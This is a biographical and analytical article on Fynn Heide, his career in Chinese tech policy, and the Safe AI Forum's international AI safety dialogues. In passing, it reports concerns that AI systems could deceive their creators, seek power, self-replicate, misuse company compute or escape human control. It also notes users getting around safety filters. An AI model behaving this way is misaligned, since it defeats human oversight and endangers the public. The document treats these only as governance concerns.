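# Fynn Heide: career path to leading the Safe AI Forum

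## Education and research on Chinese technology policy

Fynn Heide is the executive director of the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a US non-profit that promotes international cooperation on extreme risks from AI, meaning harms on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Its main programme is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together leading AI scientists and governance experts from China, the West and elsewhere. *Saad Siddiqui*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of a SAIF researcher, describes the series as a "Track 2" dialogue, the diplomatic term for talks in which people from rival countries meet as private individuals rather than envoys. According to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first dialogue in October 2023 and later co-founded SAIF. FAR.AI, a US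 non-profit that researches AI safety, housed SAIF before it became independent.

Before that, Heide researched technology policy in China. According to a short profile on FAR.AI's website, he holds a BA in Politics, Philosophy and Economics from the University of Warwick and worked on Chinese data and technology policy at the consultancies Sinolytics and Trivium China and at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank. He then became a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he studied technical AI progress and AI policy in China.

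FAR.AI gives no dates for any of this and no job titles for the first three employers. It names Sinolytics first and MERICS last, which could be reverse chronological order, as on a CV, or no particular order.

### How well the profiles support each other

The Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) listed Heide as a contributor in April 2025. SCAI's biography, *Fynn Heide* (2025), describes the three early employers and the degree in a sentence identical to FAR.AI's. The two pages are therefore one account, which Heide or SAIF probably supplied, and they differ only at the start. SCAI's heading lists Heide as executive director, but its text lists him as project director and places SAIF under FAR.AI's fiscal sponsorship (an arrangement in which an established charity receives the money and carries legal responsibility for a project that is not yet a charity). FAR.AI's version presents SAIF as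 already independent. Its profile of the other co-founder, *Conor McGurk*, opens with the same sentence except for the name, so FAR.AI seems to have rewritten the first lines of both pages and left the career histories unchanged.

MATS, a training programme that pairs newer AI safety researchers with mentors, including Heide, has two differently worded biographies of him. The one in *Fynn Heide* mentions Warwick and research on China and AI governance, and the one in *Safe AI Forum* mentions the post at GovAI. Neither mentions MERICS, Trivium China or Sinolytics. Heide may well have supplied these biographies too, so they add only a little support for the degree.

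Heide's GovAI post is much better documented than his three earlier jobs, because GovAI published his work and a second institute printed his job title. The only public evidence for the jobs at MERICS, Trivium and Sinolytics is one sentence that appears on two websites. A search on his name finds no byline at MERICS or Trivium and no staff page at MERICS or Sinolytics. This is weak evidence against the account, because consultancies do much of their writing for paying clients and organizations tend to remove former staff from their websites. The missing byline counts for slightly more at MERICS, where analysts sign their reports, though think tanks often don't credit research assistants on the cover.

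### Three employers and their subject

MERICS opened in Berlin in 2013 and describes itself on its *Privacy policy and cookies* page as one of the largest institutes in the world for research on contemporary China. It publishes for policymakers and businesses, mainly in Europe. In *China's data management*, an example of MERICS's work in Heide's field, Arcesati and Groenewegen-Lau explain how the Chinese party state controls the movement of data inside the country and across its borders. They put China's share of transnational data flows at up to 23 percent, so rules that keep data in China affect many foreign firms. A researcher on this kind of project follows new laws, draft rules and official statements, works out which agency will enforce them and how strictly, and explains them to readers who can't follow the Chinese debate themselves.

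Trivium China does similar reading for multinational companies and international investors, which it advises, according to *Trey McArver*, a speaker biography from the China-Britain Business Council. *David Tingxuan Zhang*, an author page at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the firm as a "policy research consultancy". It sells regular monitoring of government moves in a client's sector, custom research and a weekday note on the most important policy development in Beijing. McArver co-founded Trivium in 2017, according to the same biography. That is one of the few firm dates for Heide's early career, and it places his work at the firm in 2017 or later.

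Sinolytics is also a consultancy that offers companies analysis and strategy for their business in China, as described in its *Finding opportunity in transformation*. One of its consultants, Karl Heinlein, helps companies' strategy teams understand Chinese industrial and technology policy and anticipate changes in the market, according to his Sinolytics profile, *Karl Heinlein 海凯尔*. Heide's duties there may have differed.

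Chinese technology policy changed quickly in these years, and two data laws took effect in 2021. Under the Data Security Law, in force from September, Chinese authorities sort data by its importance to the state, and companies that hold "important data" face stricter duties, including limits on sending it abroad. The law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, in force from November, companies sending personal data out of China must generally use one of several legal routes, chiefly a government security assessment, a certification or a standard contract with the recipient.

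Suppose a European carmaker wants its Chinese subsidiary to send customer records to headquarters. Someone has to establish whether any of the records count as important data, how many customers they cover and which route applies. The answers also shift over time. From September 2022, a company that handled the personal data of more than a million people needed the government assessment before it could export any of it, and in March 2024 regulators loosened the thresholds. This is the sort of problem for which companies hire a consultancy on Chinese data policy. (The laws are background here. No public document links Heide to a particular analysis of them.)

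In July 2023 Chinese regulators supplemented their data rules with interim measures on generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. Companies that offer such services to the public in China must train them on lawfully obtained data and label certain kinds of output. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment. The measures exempt research that never reaches the public. In the same month Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), a guide to the rule-making process. He argued that other governments needed to understand the rules better and could learn from them.

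China's data and AI rules now overlap. For example, according to the Atlantic Council (2026), another US think tank, a provider that wants to move health data, or AI work based on it, out of China must satisfy both the ordinary transfer rules and AI-specific requirements on matters such as training data, consent and labelling. Heide's move from Chinese data policy to Chinese AI policy when he joined GovAI was therefore a fairly small change of subject.

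### Research scholar at GovAI

GovAI is a research institute that began inside the University of Oxford and became a separate non-profit in 2021. It studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and writes largely for policymakers. In June 2023, for example, it published a proposal for leading AI companies to share information with the UK government. "Research scholar" is a staff title at GovAI. *Team*, a later GovAI staff list, includes ten research scholars. Heide had left by then and is no longer among them.

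In a GovAI post of 8 June 2023, *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide argued that China's leaders had changed their minds about what kind of AI to pursue. The national AI plan of 2017 and the documents that followed it rarely mentioned general systems, meaning AI that can handle many kinds of task. In late April 2023, the Politburo, the 24-member body at the top of the Communist Party, published a meeting summary calling for the development of general AI and for attention to "risk prevention". Heide wrote that this was the first such summary to promote general AI.

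Most of the post covers two documents from the following weeks, in which the Beijing city government laid out how it planned to apply the new line. Its plans matter well beyond the city because many of China's leading AI companies are based there. City officials called the need for computing power urgent. They planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre to pool and subsidise computing for developers of large models, and they intended to use extra capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. For training data, they planned a second partnership with nine initial members, a trading platform and a way to crowdsource data labelling.

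Heide also picked out the safety provisions. The city wanted independent non-profit bodies to develop tests for AI models, and it wanted regulators to assess any model with "social mobilisation capabilities". The same concern appeared in the national measures a month later. The city also showed interest in research on "intent alignment", which means getting an AI system to do what its users intend. Heide called this interesting because some leading Western AI companies treated the same problem as central to safety. He left open whether Beijing would create strong oversight in practice.

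His boldest conclusion was that the city's worry about computing power was a "clear signal" that US export controls on advanced chips were holding back Chinese industrial policy. That goes a little further than his evidence. The documents, as he presents them, show a shortage, but he quotes no passage in which officials blame the controls for it. Demand for chips was rising steeply everywhere in early 2023, which may also have contributed. Earlier in the post, he writes more cautiously that the controls had "likely" made the problem worse.

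The post is also the best available evidence on whether Heide reads Chinese, since none of the profiles mentions languages. He sets Chinese phrases beside their English translations throughout, and in a footnote he discusses the term 通用人工智能, which translators render as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence" depending on context. The first translation makes the Politburo appear to be aiming at human-level machines, while the last could describe an ordinary chatbot. Heide used "general artificial intelligence" and quoted a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*. This suggests a working knowledge of written Chinese, though a colleague could have helped, and it is not evidence of how well he speaks the language.

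On 31 October 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a longer work by Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), *International AI safety dialogues*. The byline still lists Heide as a research scholar at GovAI, the latest dated evidence of that post. The three describe themselves as specialists in AI governance as it relates to international relations, China studies or both. Nothing in the report shows who wrote which part.

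It is a handbook for people who organise meetings on catastrophic AI risk between participants from US and Chinese institutions, mainly technical experts who do not represent their governments. Almost nobody had written about such meetings before, so the authors studied three earlier cases, above all the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control. They also drew on handbooks on unofficial diplomacy and their own experience of the field. They acknowledged that this method had weaknesses. For instance, the handbooks deal mostly with violent conflicts, often between groups within one country.

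The paper advises organisers to find funders whom neither side regards as partisan, because Pugwash lost credibility in the United States by taking a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics saw as sympathetic to communism. Participants should be free to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. Singapore and Switzerland would be suitable venues, since both have fairly good relations with Washington and Beijing. The paper also suggests that experts from the two countries draw up a shared glossary of AI safety terms, partly because agreeing on it would itself be a form of cooperation.

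Some passages depend on knowledge of Chinese institutions. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants would, which could limit what they felt able to say and affect how others understood them. Their example was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading AI developer that is also partly a government body and arguably has no US equivalent. They did not think this was a reason to exclude Chinese participants. They also discussed a survey of 51 experts in which 98 percent agreed with each of the five most popular safety measures, such as outside audits of powerful models. The survey seemed to have reached only people in the West, and a dialogue could show whether Chinese experts agreed.

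The report also discusses possible harms. A meeting meant to spread concern about AI could instead spread enthusiasm for building it, or let technical know-how leak between competitors. Participants might also suffer at home if outsiders accused them of dealing with an adversary. The report recommends keeping discussion away from military uses and technical specifics, and inviting people from third countries so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers. It acknowledges its authors' "limited experience with safety dialogues in particular". The first IDAIS meeting, which Heide had helped to develop, took place that month.

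## From the first scientists' dialogue to an independent organisation

Four scientists convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The other two were Stuart Russell, a UC Berkeley professor who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The partner bodies were CHAI, FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions of world affairs. FAR.AI said in its own notice, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), that it had "organized and facilitated" the event.

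CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text of the scientists' joint statement. CHAI published this press release on 31 October, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. FAR.AI's events page also dates the scientists' meeting to 31 October, but this must be wrong, because CHAI wrote that they had met "earlier this month" and FAR.AI's notice, dated 30 October, already reports the outcome.

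Only four of the nineteen signatories held posts at Chinese institutions, but all four were senior: Yao, Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

### What the scientists asked for

The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They feared that terrorists might soon use it to develop weapons of mass destruction, since users could easily get around developers' safety filters. They also feared that future systems might escape human control altogether, and that even systems that worked as intended could destabilise existing institutions.

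Their main demand of governments was compulsory registration for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability, so that governments would know which powerful models existed and who was running them. This would include open-source copies and modified versions, which is probably the hardest part to enforce, because anyone can download and alter a published model without telling its developer. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. These developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave. Officials could later check the predictions against what happened.

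The scientists also wanted governments to define red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. The Ditchley statement didn't specify any red lines, but participants in the next dialogue, in Beijing, proposed some.

CHAI published the statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ slightly on this point. In English, developers "should" demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that their systems will not cross the lines, while in Chinese they "must" (必须) prove it to obtain the regulators' approval (批准). The Chinese wording is closer to a licensing system, in which a company may not proceed until an official agrees. The difference may be an accident of translation, but Heide and his co-authors recommended a shared glossary with this sort of gap in mind.

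The scientists' most specific demand was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They asked governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. In the statement, safety includes protection against malicious users and rare failures, so a company could meet some of the target with reliability work it would have done anyway.

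### Heide's part in the meeting

CHAI's release lists Heide last among the signatories, as a research scholar at GovAI, and also names him as press contact, with a FAR.AI email address set up for the dialogues. This is the best dated record of his change of job. At the end of October 2023 he still held his research post but was already answering journalists' questions about an event that FAR.AI had organised. His press role identifies him as one of the organisers. His signature alone would be weak evidence of that, because Elizabeth Seger, another GovAI research scholar, also signed.

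A later version of the list, on the page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, gives Heide's title as "Executive Director, Safe AI Forum" among the signatories of the Oxford statement. He almost certainly did not have that title when he signed. The page has one up-to-date entry for each person, so it also reflects Seger's move to the think tank Demos and the law professor Gillian Hadfield's move from Toronto to Johns Hopkins.

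The same page marks Conor McGurk as an Oxford signatory, but neither CHAI's release nor the Oxford section of IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists him. The tag is probably an error in compiling the entries. His absence from the lists doesn't count against FAR.AI's account that he helped develop the meeting, since organisers of such events often don't sign the result.

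### Founding SAIF with Conor McGurk

FAR.AI is also the main source for when the two founded SAIF. Its events page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, places the founding after the Oxford dialogue, and its later announcement, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), dates the start of the project to 2023. Together, these put the founding in the last weeks of that year, or in October at the earliest. In its notice of 30 October, FAR.AI mentioned neither the founders nor a new organisation, saying only that it would "continue supporting this initiative as it evolves".

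McGurk came from industry. He led a team of engineers at Meta that worked on data transparency and partnerships with academics, according to FAR.AI's profile, *Conor McGurk*. He had also been a technology strategy consultant at Deloitte and has a degree in philosophy and computer science from the University of British Columbia. At SAIF, he became managing director and Heide became executive director. In a small non-profit, the executive director usually answers to the board and represents the organisation in public, while a managing director runs daily operations. This split would suit their backgrounds, as Heide knew Chinese policy and McGurk had managed a team, but SAIF has not published how they divide their duties.

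Neither founder seems to have published an account of why they started SAIF. The closest thing is the handbook on safety dialogues that Heide co-wrote, which came out on the same day as CHAI's press release. In it, Guest and colleagues argued that the United States and China both led in building powerful AI but got on so badly that cooperation on safety was unlikely to develop without help. They suggested that dialogues could be a "stepping stone" to agreements between governments, such as a treaty or a global regulator. A public summary after each meeting might also prevent a deadlock in which each country neglects safety because it assumes the other will too.

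The handbook notes that people who meet repeatedly can form especially strong relationships, which supports the case for a permanent organisation. A single conference can't build such relationships, and professors with laboratories to run are unlikely to organise a series themselves, because someone has to raise money, keep in touch with participants between meetings and find the next venue. Heide plausibly had this in mind, although he was one of the handbook's three authors and McGurk was not among them.

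The scientists' demands at Ditchley also resemble the handbook's suggestions for discussion. The handbook proposed licences for training advanced models, safety tests before release and tracking of large computing clusters. The scientists called for registration, outside audits and monitoring of large data centres. The resemblance isn't good evidence that Heide drafted the statement, because Guest and colleagues had taken their list from well-known papers in the field. The organisers departed from the handbook by choosing Britain, a close US ally, instead of a neutral venue.

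### How fiscal sponsorship works

Fiscal sponsorship lets a new project in the United States begin work before it has its own 501(c)(3) status, the federal tax exemption for charities. Donors usually want a tax deduction, which they get only if the recipient has this status. Private foundations can give to other groups, but they then have to supervise how the money is spent. To obtain the status, the founders would need to set up a corporation, appoint a board and apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which can take many months to decide.

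The founders sign an agreement with an existing charity. Donors give to that charity and specify the project they want to support. The charity sets the money aside for the project, pays the bills and typically keeps a fee, often 5 to 10 percent. In the most complete form of the arrangement, the project is not a separate legal entity. The charity employs its staff, signs its contracts and is liable if something goes wrong. The founders direct the daily work, but the charity's board has the final say over the money because the board's organisation is legally responsible for using it for charitable purposes.

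Once the project has its own corporation and tax exemption, donors can give to it directly. It still needs payroll, insurance, bookkeeping and a bank account before it can take over from the sponsor. The sponsor then transfers the remaining funds, and staff and contracts move to the new organisation, often at different times. From then on, the new board is responsible for the organisation and can hire or dismiss its director.

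SAIF seems to have used the complete form. SCAI's biography, *Fynn Heide*, refers to "his work at FAR.AI", which suggests that FAR.AI was formally his employer. FAR.AI also received money for SAIF. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mostly on behalf of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lists $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum in its main 2024 round, with FAR.AI as the receiving charity.

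The fund lists a second 2024 grant, of $500,000 for the dialogues, from a separate committee. This one went to the "Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute", apparently SAIF's legal name. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two more grants to the same body for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports two undated Open Philanthropy grants to SAIF totalling $1,167,513. Together these grants come to about $2.7 million.

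The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page states that SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs. None of the listed funders is an AI lab, though Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. The policy matches the handbook's advice to avoid funders whom either side might distrust.

Adam Gleave, chief executive of SAIF's former sponsor FAR.AI and another signatory at Ditchley Park, joined SAIF's board to provide continuity and strategic guidance, according to FAR.AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave* also lists the board seat. Gleave holds it in a personal capacity, so FAR.AI has no formal vote at SAIF, and as a board member Gleave must act in SAIF's interest. The head of the former sponsor still helps oversee Heide, but would normally have to step aside from any decision about dealings between the two organisations.

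### When SAIF became independent

FAR.AI has published different dates for the separation. Its events page dates it to the second half of 2024, while its profiles of Heide and McGurk date SAIF's independent launch to 2025. The announcement that the process "has now been completed" is dated 1 May 2025.

A gradual transfer explains most of this. According to the announcement, the two teams began to move SAIF's activities across only after SAIF had obtained its tax exemption. If the exemption came in late 2024 and the move ended the following spring, the events page gives the start of the process and the profiles give the end. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund named FAR.AI as the recipient of one grant and SAIF's own corporation as the recipient of the other, which fits this sequence. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fund groups grants by the round in which it recommended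 them, and some of the money may have arrived later.

In September 2024, a press release about the third dialogue, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, still described SAIF as "a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI", so the separation cannot have been complete by then. On its website, SAIF calls itself a 501(c)(3) non-profit and mentions "three convenings so far", so it probably wrote the page between the third dialogue and the fourth, in July 2025. The page is not a careful record, however, as it misdates the Oxford meeting to 2024.

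The events page is the one source that doesn't quite fit, because it describes SAIF as "spinning out" into an independent entity in late 2024, not as starting to do so. Someone has evidently edited that sentence, which contains a stray "towards", and it may originally have described a plan. SAIF most likely became a tax-exempt charity in the second half of 2024 and a fully separate organisation by 1 May 2025. The IRS's letter granting the exemption would settle the first date, although the IRS often backdates an exemption to the day a charity was incorporated, which can produce conflicting dates.

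Heide's two titles fit SAIF's change from a project to an independent charity. "Project director" suited the person running a project inside FAR.AI, which had its own chief executive, and "executive director" is the usual US title for the head of an independent charity. SCAI's page, dated 26 April 2025, uses "executive director" in its heading and "project director" in the biography below, probably because Heide or SAIF had updated only the heading. FAR.AI announced five days later that the separation was complete. The heading is the earliest dated use of "executive director" for Heide, since the undated lists show current titles beside old signatures. US non-profits use "executive director" and "chief executive" for much the same post, so a host who introduces Heide as SAIF's CEO isn't necessarily reporting a promotion.

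## Work as executive director

SAIF's output is the clearest guide to Heide's job. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* lists the dialogues, research on AI governance, advice to other non-profits with similar aims, and workshops. Most of the public record is about the dialogues. There have been four since Ditchley Park, in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

### How a dialogue works

A dialogue lasts two to four days and begins in private, with scientists and governance experts comparing their research and discussing policy. In Venice, for example, the sessions covered early-warning thresholds (signs that an AI system is close to a dangerous ability), government AI safety institutes, international governance, and verification (checking that developers and states are keeping their promises). The participants then write a consensus statement based on the discussions and sign it by name.

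According to IDAIS, they then presented the text to senior Chinese officials and company executives at the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. In Venice, they presented it to policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

The scientists can therefore ask for things without government approval, but no government has promised them anything. The public summaries don't name or quote the Chinese officials. IDAIS reports that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but this is the organisers' own account, and the officials may just have been polite.

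IDAIS doesn't disclose who writes the first draft. Some thirty people from rival countries can hardly write a policy text from scratch in a day or two, so someone probably circulates a draft beforehand, and SAIF's staff are the obvious candidates. If so, drafting would be among the most influential and least visible parts of Heide's job.

### From red lines to cyberattacks

The second dialogue took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at a hotel beside Beijing's Summer Palace. IDAIS's summary does not name a host. The signatories proposed red lines prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, as well as systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

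Thirteen of the 24 signatories in Beijing were Chinese, by a count of IDAIS's list, up from a small minority at Ditchley Park. They included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, so people who build advanced AI in China endorsed limits on it. Nobody from a leading American developer signed in Beijing, though Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice six months later.

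SAIF held the Venice dialogue from 5 to 8 September 2024 with the Berggruen Institute, a US think tank. The dialogue's central idea was that AI safety is a "global public good". Economists use this term for something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it, such as the eradication of a disease. Each country is tempted to leave the cost to the others, which is a reason to organise the work jointly.

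The Venice signatories proposed international agreements and institutions to prepare for AI emergencies, and fuller safety guarantees from the developers of advanced systems. They also wanted more money for safety and for research into verification. Verification research may matter most between governments that distrust each other, because they will hesitate to sign an agreement they can't check.

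In Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article that followed the meeting, the magazine praised the Venice consensus as the most substantive so far and compared the series to the scientists' meetings of the Cold War. This is not an independent verdict, since the Berggruen Institute publishes Noema. (The article also places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park, where governments met, instead of Ditchley Park.)

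The Shanghai dialogue, held from 22 to 25 July 2025, covered deception by AI systems and the possibility that people could lose control of them. SAIF hosted it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops AI models, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Andrew Yao. Bengio took part remotely, according to a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu by 古 (2025), *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*.

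The Ditchley scientists had feared that future systems might escape human control, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing ones "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring before and after it. They again called for red lines, this time adding that outsiders must be able to verify compliance and that an international body should coordinate the checks. They also called for research on systems that are safe from the start, so that developers don't have to add protections later.

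Heide signed all three statements, according to IDAIS. FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him only for Oxford, Beijing and Venice, but its Shanghai entries are clearly incomplete, since they omit Geoffrey Hinton, whose attendance the same page announces.

SAIF and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth dialogue at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded, published the full statement in English and Chinese in its news item *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement mainly concerns people who use AI to attack others. The signatories predicted that within a year, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states previously had. They thought some damage was likely because preparations had lagged.

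For cyberattacks, the signatories proposed that governments and developers agree on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay making it widely available. Trusted defenders would get early access and could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to establish these rules because they considered voluntary commitments insufficient. They thought delays were especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall.

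They expected biological misuse to develop more slowly. Their most urgent request on this risk was that companies that make DNA to order be required to check whether requested sequences are dangerous. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to filter the most hazardous biological knowledge out of training data, though they acknowledged that this would only slow its spread.

The choice of subject probably made agreement easier, because Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear terrorists and criminals with state-level weapons. In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University similarly called a sweeping US–Chinese framework "unrealistic" and favoured narrow cooperation on clearly shared risks, aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, appears in the London statement only as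 a further risk for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning.

The numbers in the English and Chinese texts again differ. In English, the signatories appeal for action "with trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake". In the official Chinese translation, the stakes are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, so the economic figure is about ten times lower and the human one about ten times higher. This is presumably a slip and doesn't affect the proposals, but it is awkward in a text meant to give two governments the same picture of a threat.

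It is unconfirmed whether Heide signed the declaration in London, because the text of the Tsinghua reports names only the best-known participants. In March 2026, weeks before the meeting, he led a SAIF delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI, where they discussed AI safety with Yao, its dean, and other experts, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Yao travelled to London the following month, though Tsinghua IIIS does not connect the two trips.

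### A paper on automated AI research

SAIF also works on problems that the dialogues leave open. One of the Beijing red lines was that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance, but it was unclear what would count as meaningful approval if AI agents were doing most of the work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem, drawing on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government.

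The paper, from April 2025, has thirteen authors. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, a US AI safety organisation, and Isabella Duan of SAIF were the core contributors. The paper lists the other eleven, including Heide, alphabetically, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed. Four authors worked at SAIF and five at Chinese universities or laboratories.

The authors set out two thresholds, with two recommendations for each. An AI company reaches the first when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering, meaning that losing the agents would reduce its productivity more than losing half of its software engineers and researchers. At that point, developers should still thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe. They should also be able to detect serious misuse of the company's computing power by its own agents.

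The second threshold concerns speed. AI agents would cross it if they could quickly improve themselves or other systems, for instance within a year, to catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training at the time. The paper recommends that, before this point, companies promptly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge, including from systems they use only internally. It also recommends that companies have security strong enough to prevent anyone, human or AI, from stealing their critical software.

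The thresholds are not binding, and Clymer and colleagues call them "communication tools, not triggers for action". Under the third recommendation, American and Chinese companies would inform their own governments, but neither government would have to tell the other. This is narrower than one might expect from an organisation devoted to international cooperation. It was probably as much as a group from both countries could agree on, and governments need the information before they can share it.

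The authors wrote that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Based on the trend at the time, they projected that AI agents might be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert a working week by early 2027. According to the London statement, by April 2026 frontier systems were already finishing coding work in hours that would take teams of experts weeks.

### Staff and smaller programmes

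Heide leads a small remote team. Its fellowship advert, reposted as Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Fellow, Safe AI Forum*, lists staff in London, San Francisco, Boston, Toronto and New York. None of them is in China, although the advert describes "a considerable amount" of SAIF's work as involving the country. Visits such as the one to Tsinghua are therefore more important.

Two of the staff, Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan, are policy researchers. Siddiqui has a master's degree from Tsinghua and studied possible areas of cooperation between China and the West on AI safety at GovAI, according to FAR.AI's profile of Siddiqui. Duan developed ways to assess the social impact of frontier models during internships at Google DeepMind and GovAI, according to FAR.AI's *Isabella Duan*. The head of events, Lilian Hughes, came from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, and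 had worked for the Australian High Commission in London, according to *Lilian Hughes*. Heide, Siddiqui and Duan have all spent time at GovAI, which suggests that SAIF recruits largely from a network Heide already knew.

The advert offers fellowships of six or twelve months at $80,000 to $140,000 a year. Fellows might study which international agreements would be feasible if powerful AI arrives soon, or design bodies through which countries could share reports of AI incidents. They might also help academics from different countries work together on verification, deception and risk thresholds, all topics discussed at the dialogues. Much less public information is available about SAIF's advisory work, as its website doesn't name the non-profits it advises.

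SAIF's staff also contribute to other organisations' projects. Heide contributed to the Singapore Conference on AI, which brought researchers together in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Siddiqui contributed to the resulting document and to the new edition, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Siddiqui and Duan are also mentors at MATS, where Heide's field is policy and governance, according to *Fynn Heide*. MATS gives Heide's h-index, a measure of how often others cite someone's papers, as 1, which is very low for a researcher but unremarkable for someone who mainly runs an organisation.

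### What Heide has said himself

Heide seems to have published nothing alone since he became head of SAIF. The latest solo piece a search turned up is his GovAI post from June 2023. The search also found no interviews, recorded talks or press quotations, and no comment from him on the official US–China AI talks of 2026. His FAR.AI profile lists no publications, but it is incomplete, since it omits the 2025 paper. He may well have spoken on panels or in Chinese without leaving an easily searchable record.

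His views since 2023 must therefore be inferred mostly from texts he signed with others. His signature on a consensus statement shows that he could accept the whole document, but he may not have chosen its priorities. Omissions are even harder to interpret. In 2023, for instance, Heide argued that US chip export controls were holding back Chinese industrial policy. The London statement doesn't mention the controls, but a text that needed both Chinese and American signatures would probably have left them out whatever he thought.

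SAIF's publications are somewhat better evidence, since Heide is responsible for what the organisation does. Its stated mission is to "drive global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks" and to ensure that everyone shares in the benefits of AI. The fellowship advert adds a practical concern about whether states could reach agreements quickly enough if AI advances fast. Neither text lists him as an author.

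His silence may be deliberate, since he has to persuade former Chinese officials and American scientists to meet and has little to gain from taking public positions on disputes between their countries.

### Effect on governments

There is good reason to doubt that the dialogues have changed what governments do. After one round of official talks in May 2024, the United States and China did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to aisafetychina. They did agree later in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The Venice, Shanghai and London dialogues took place during those two years, and the signatories called for international cooperation each time.

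Governments may also have different priorities from the scientists. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the consultations before one official meeting, and these drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI.

The best reply is that unofficial talks are most useful when official ones have stopped, and that they work slowly, by changing which subjects influential people take seriously. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found something similar in its history of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Senior Chinese figures had helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China by taking part in international forums and signing international statements.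 This supports the dialogues only indirectly, because Carnegie's examples are the Bletchley summit and a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the history, had also written the handbook on safety dialogues together with Heide.

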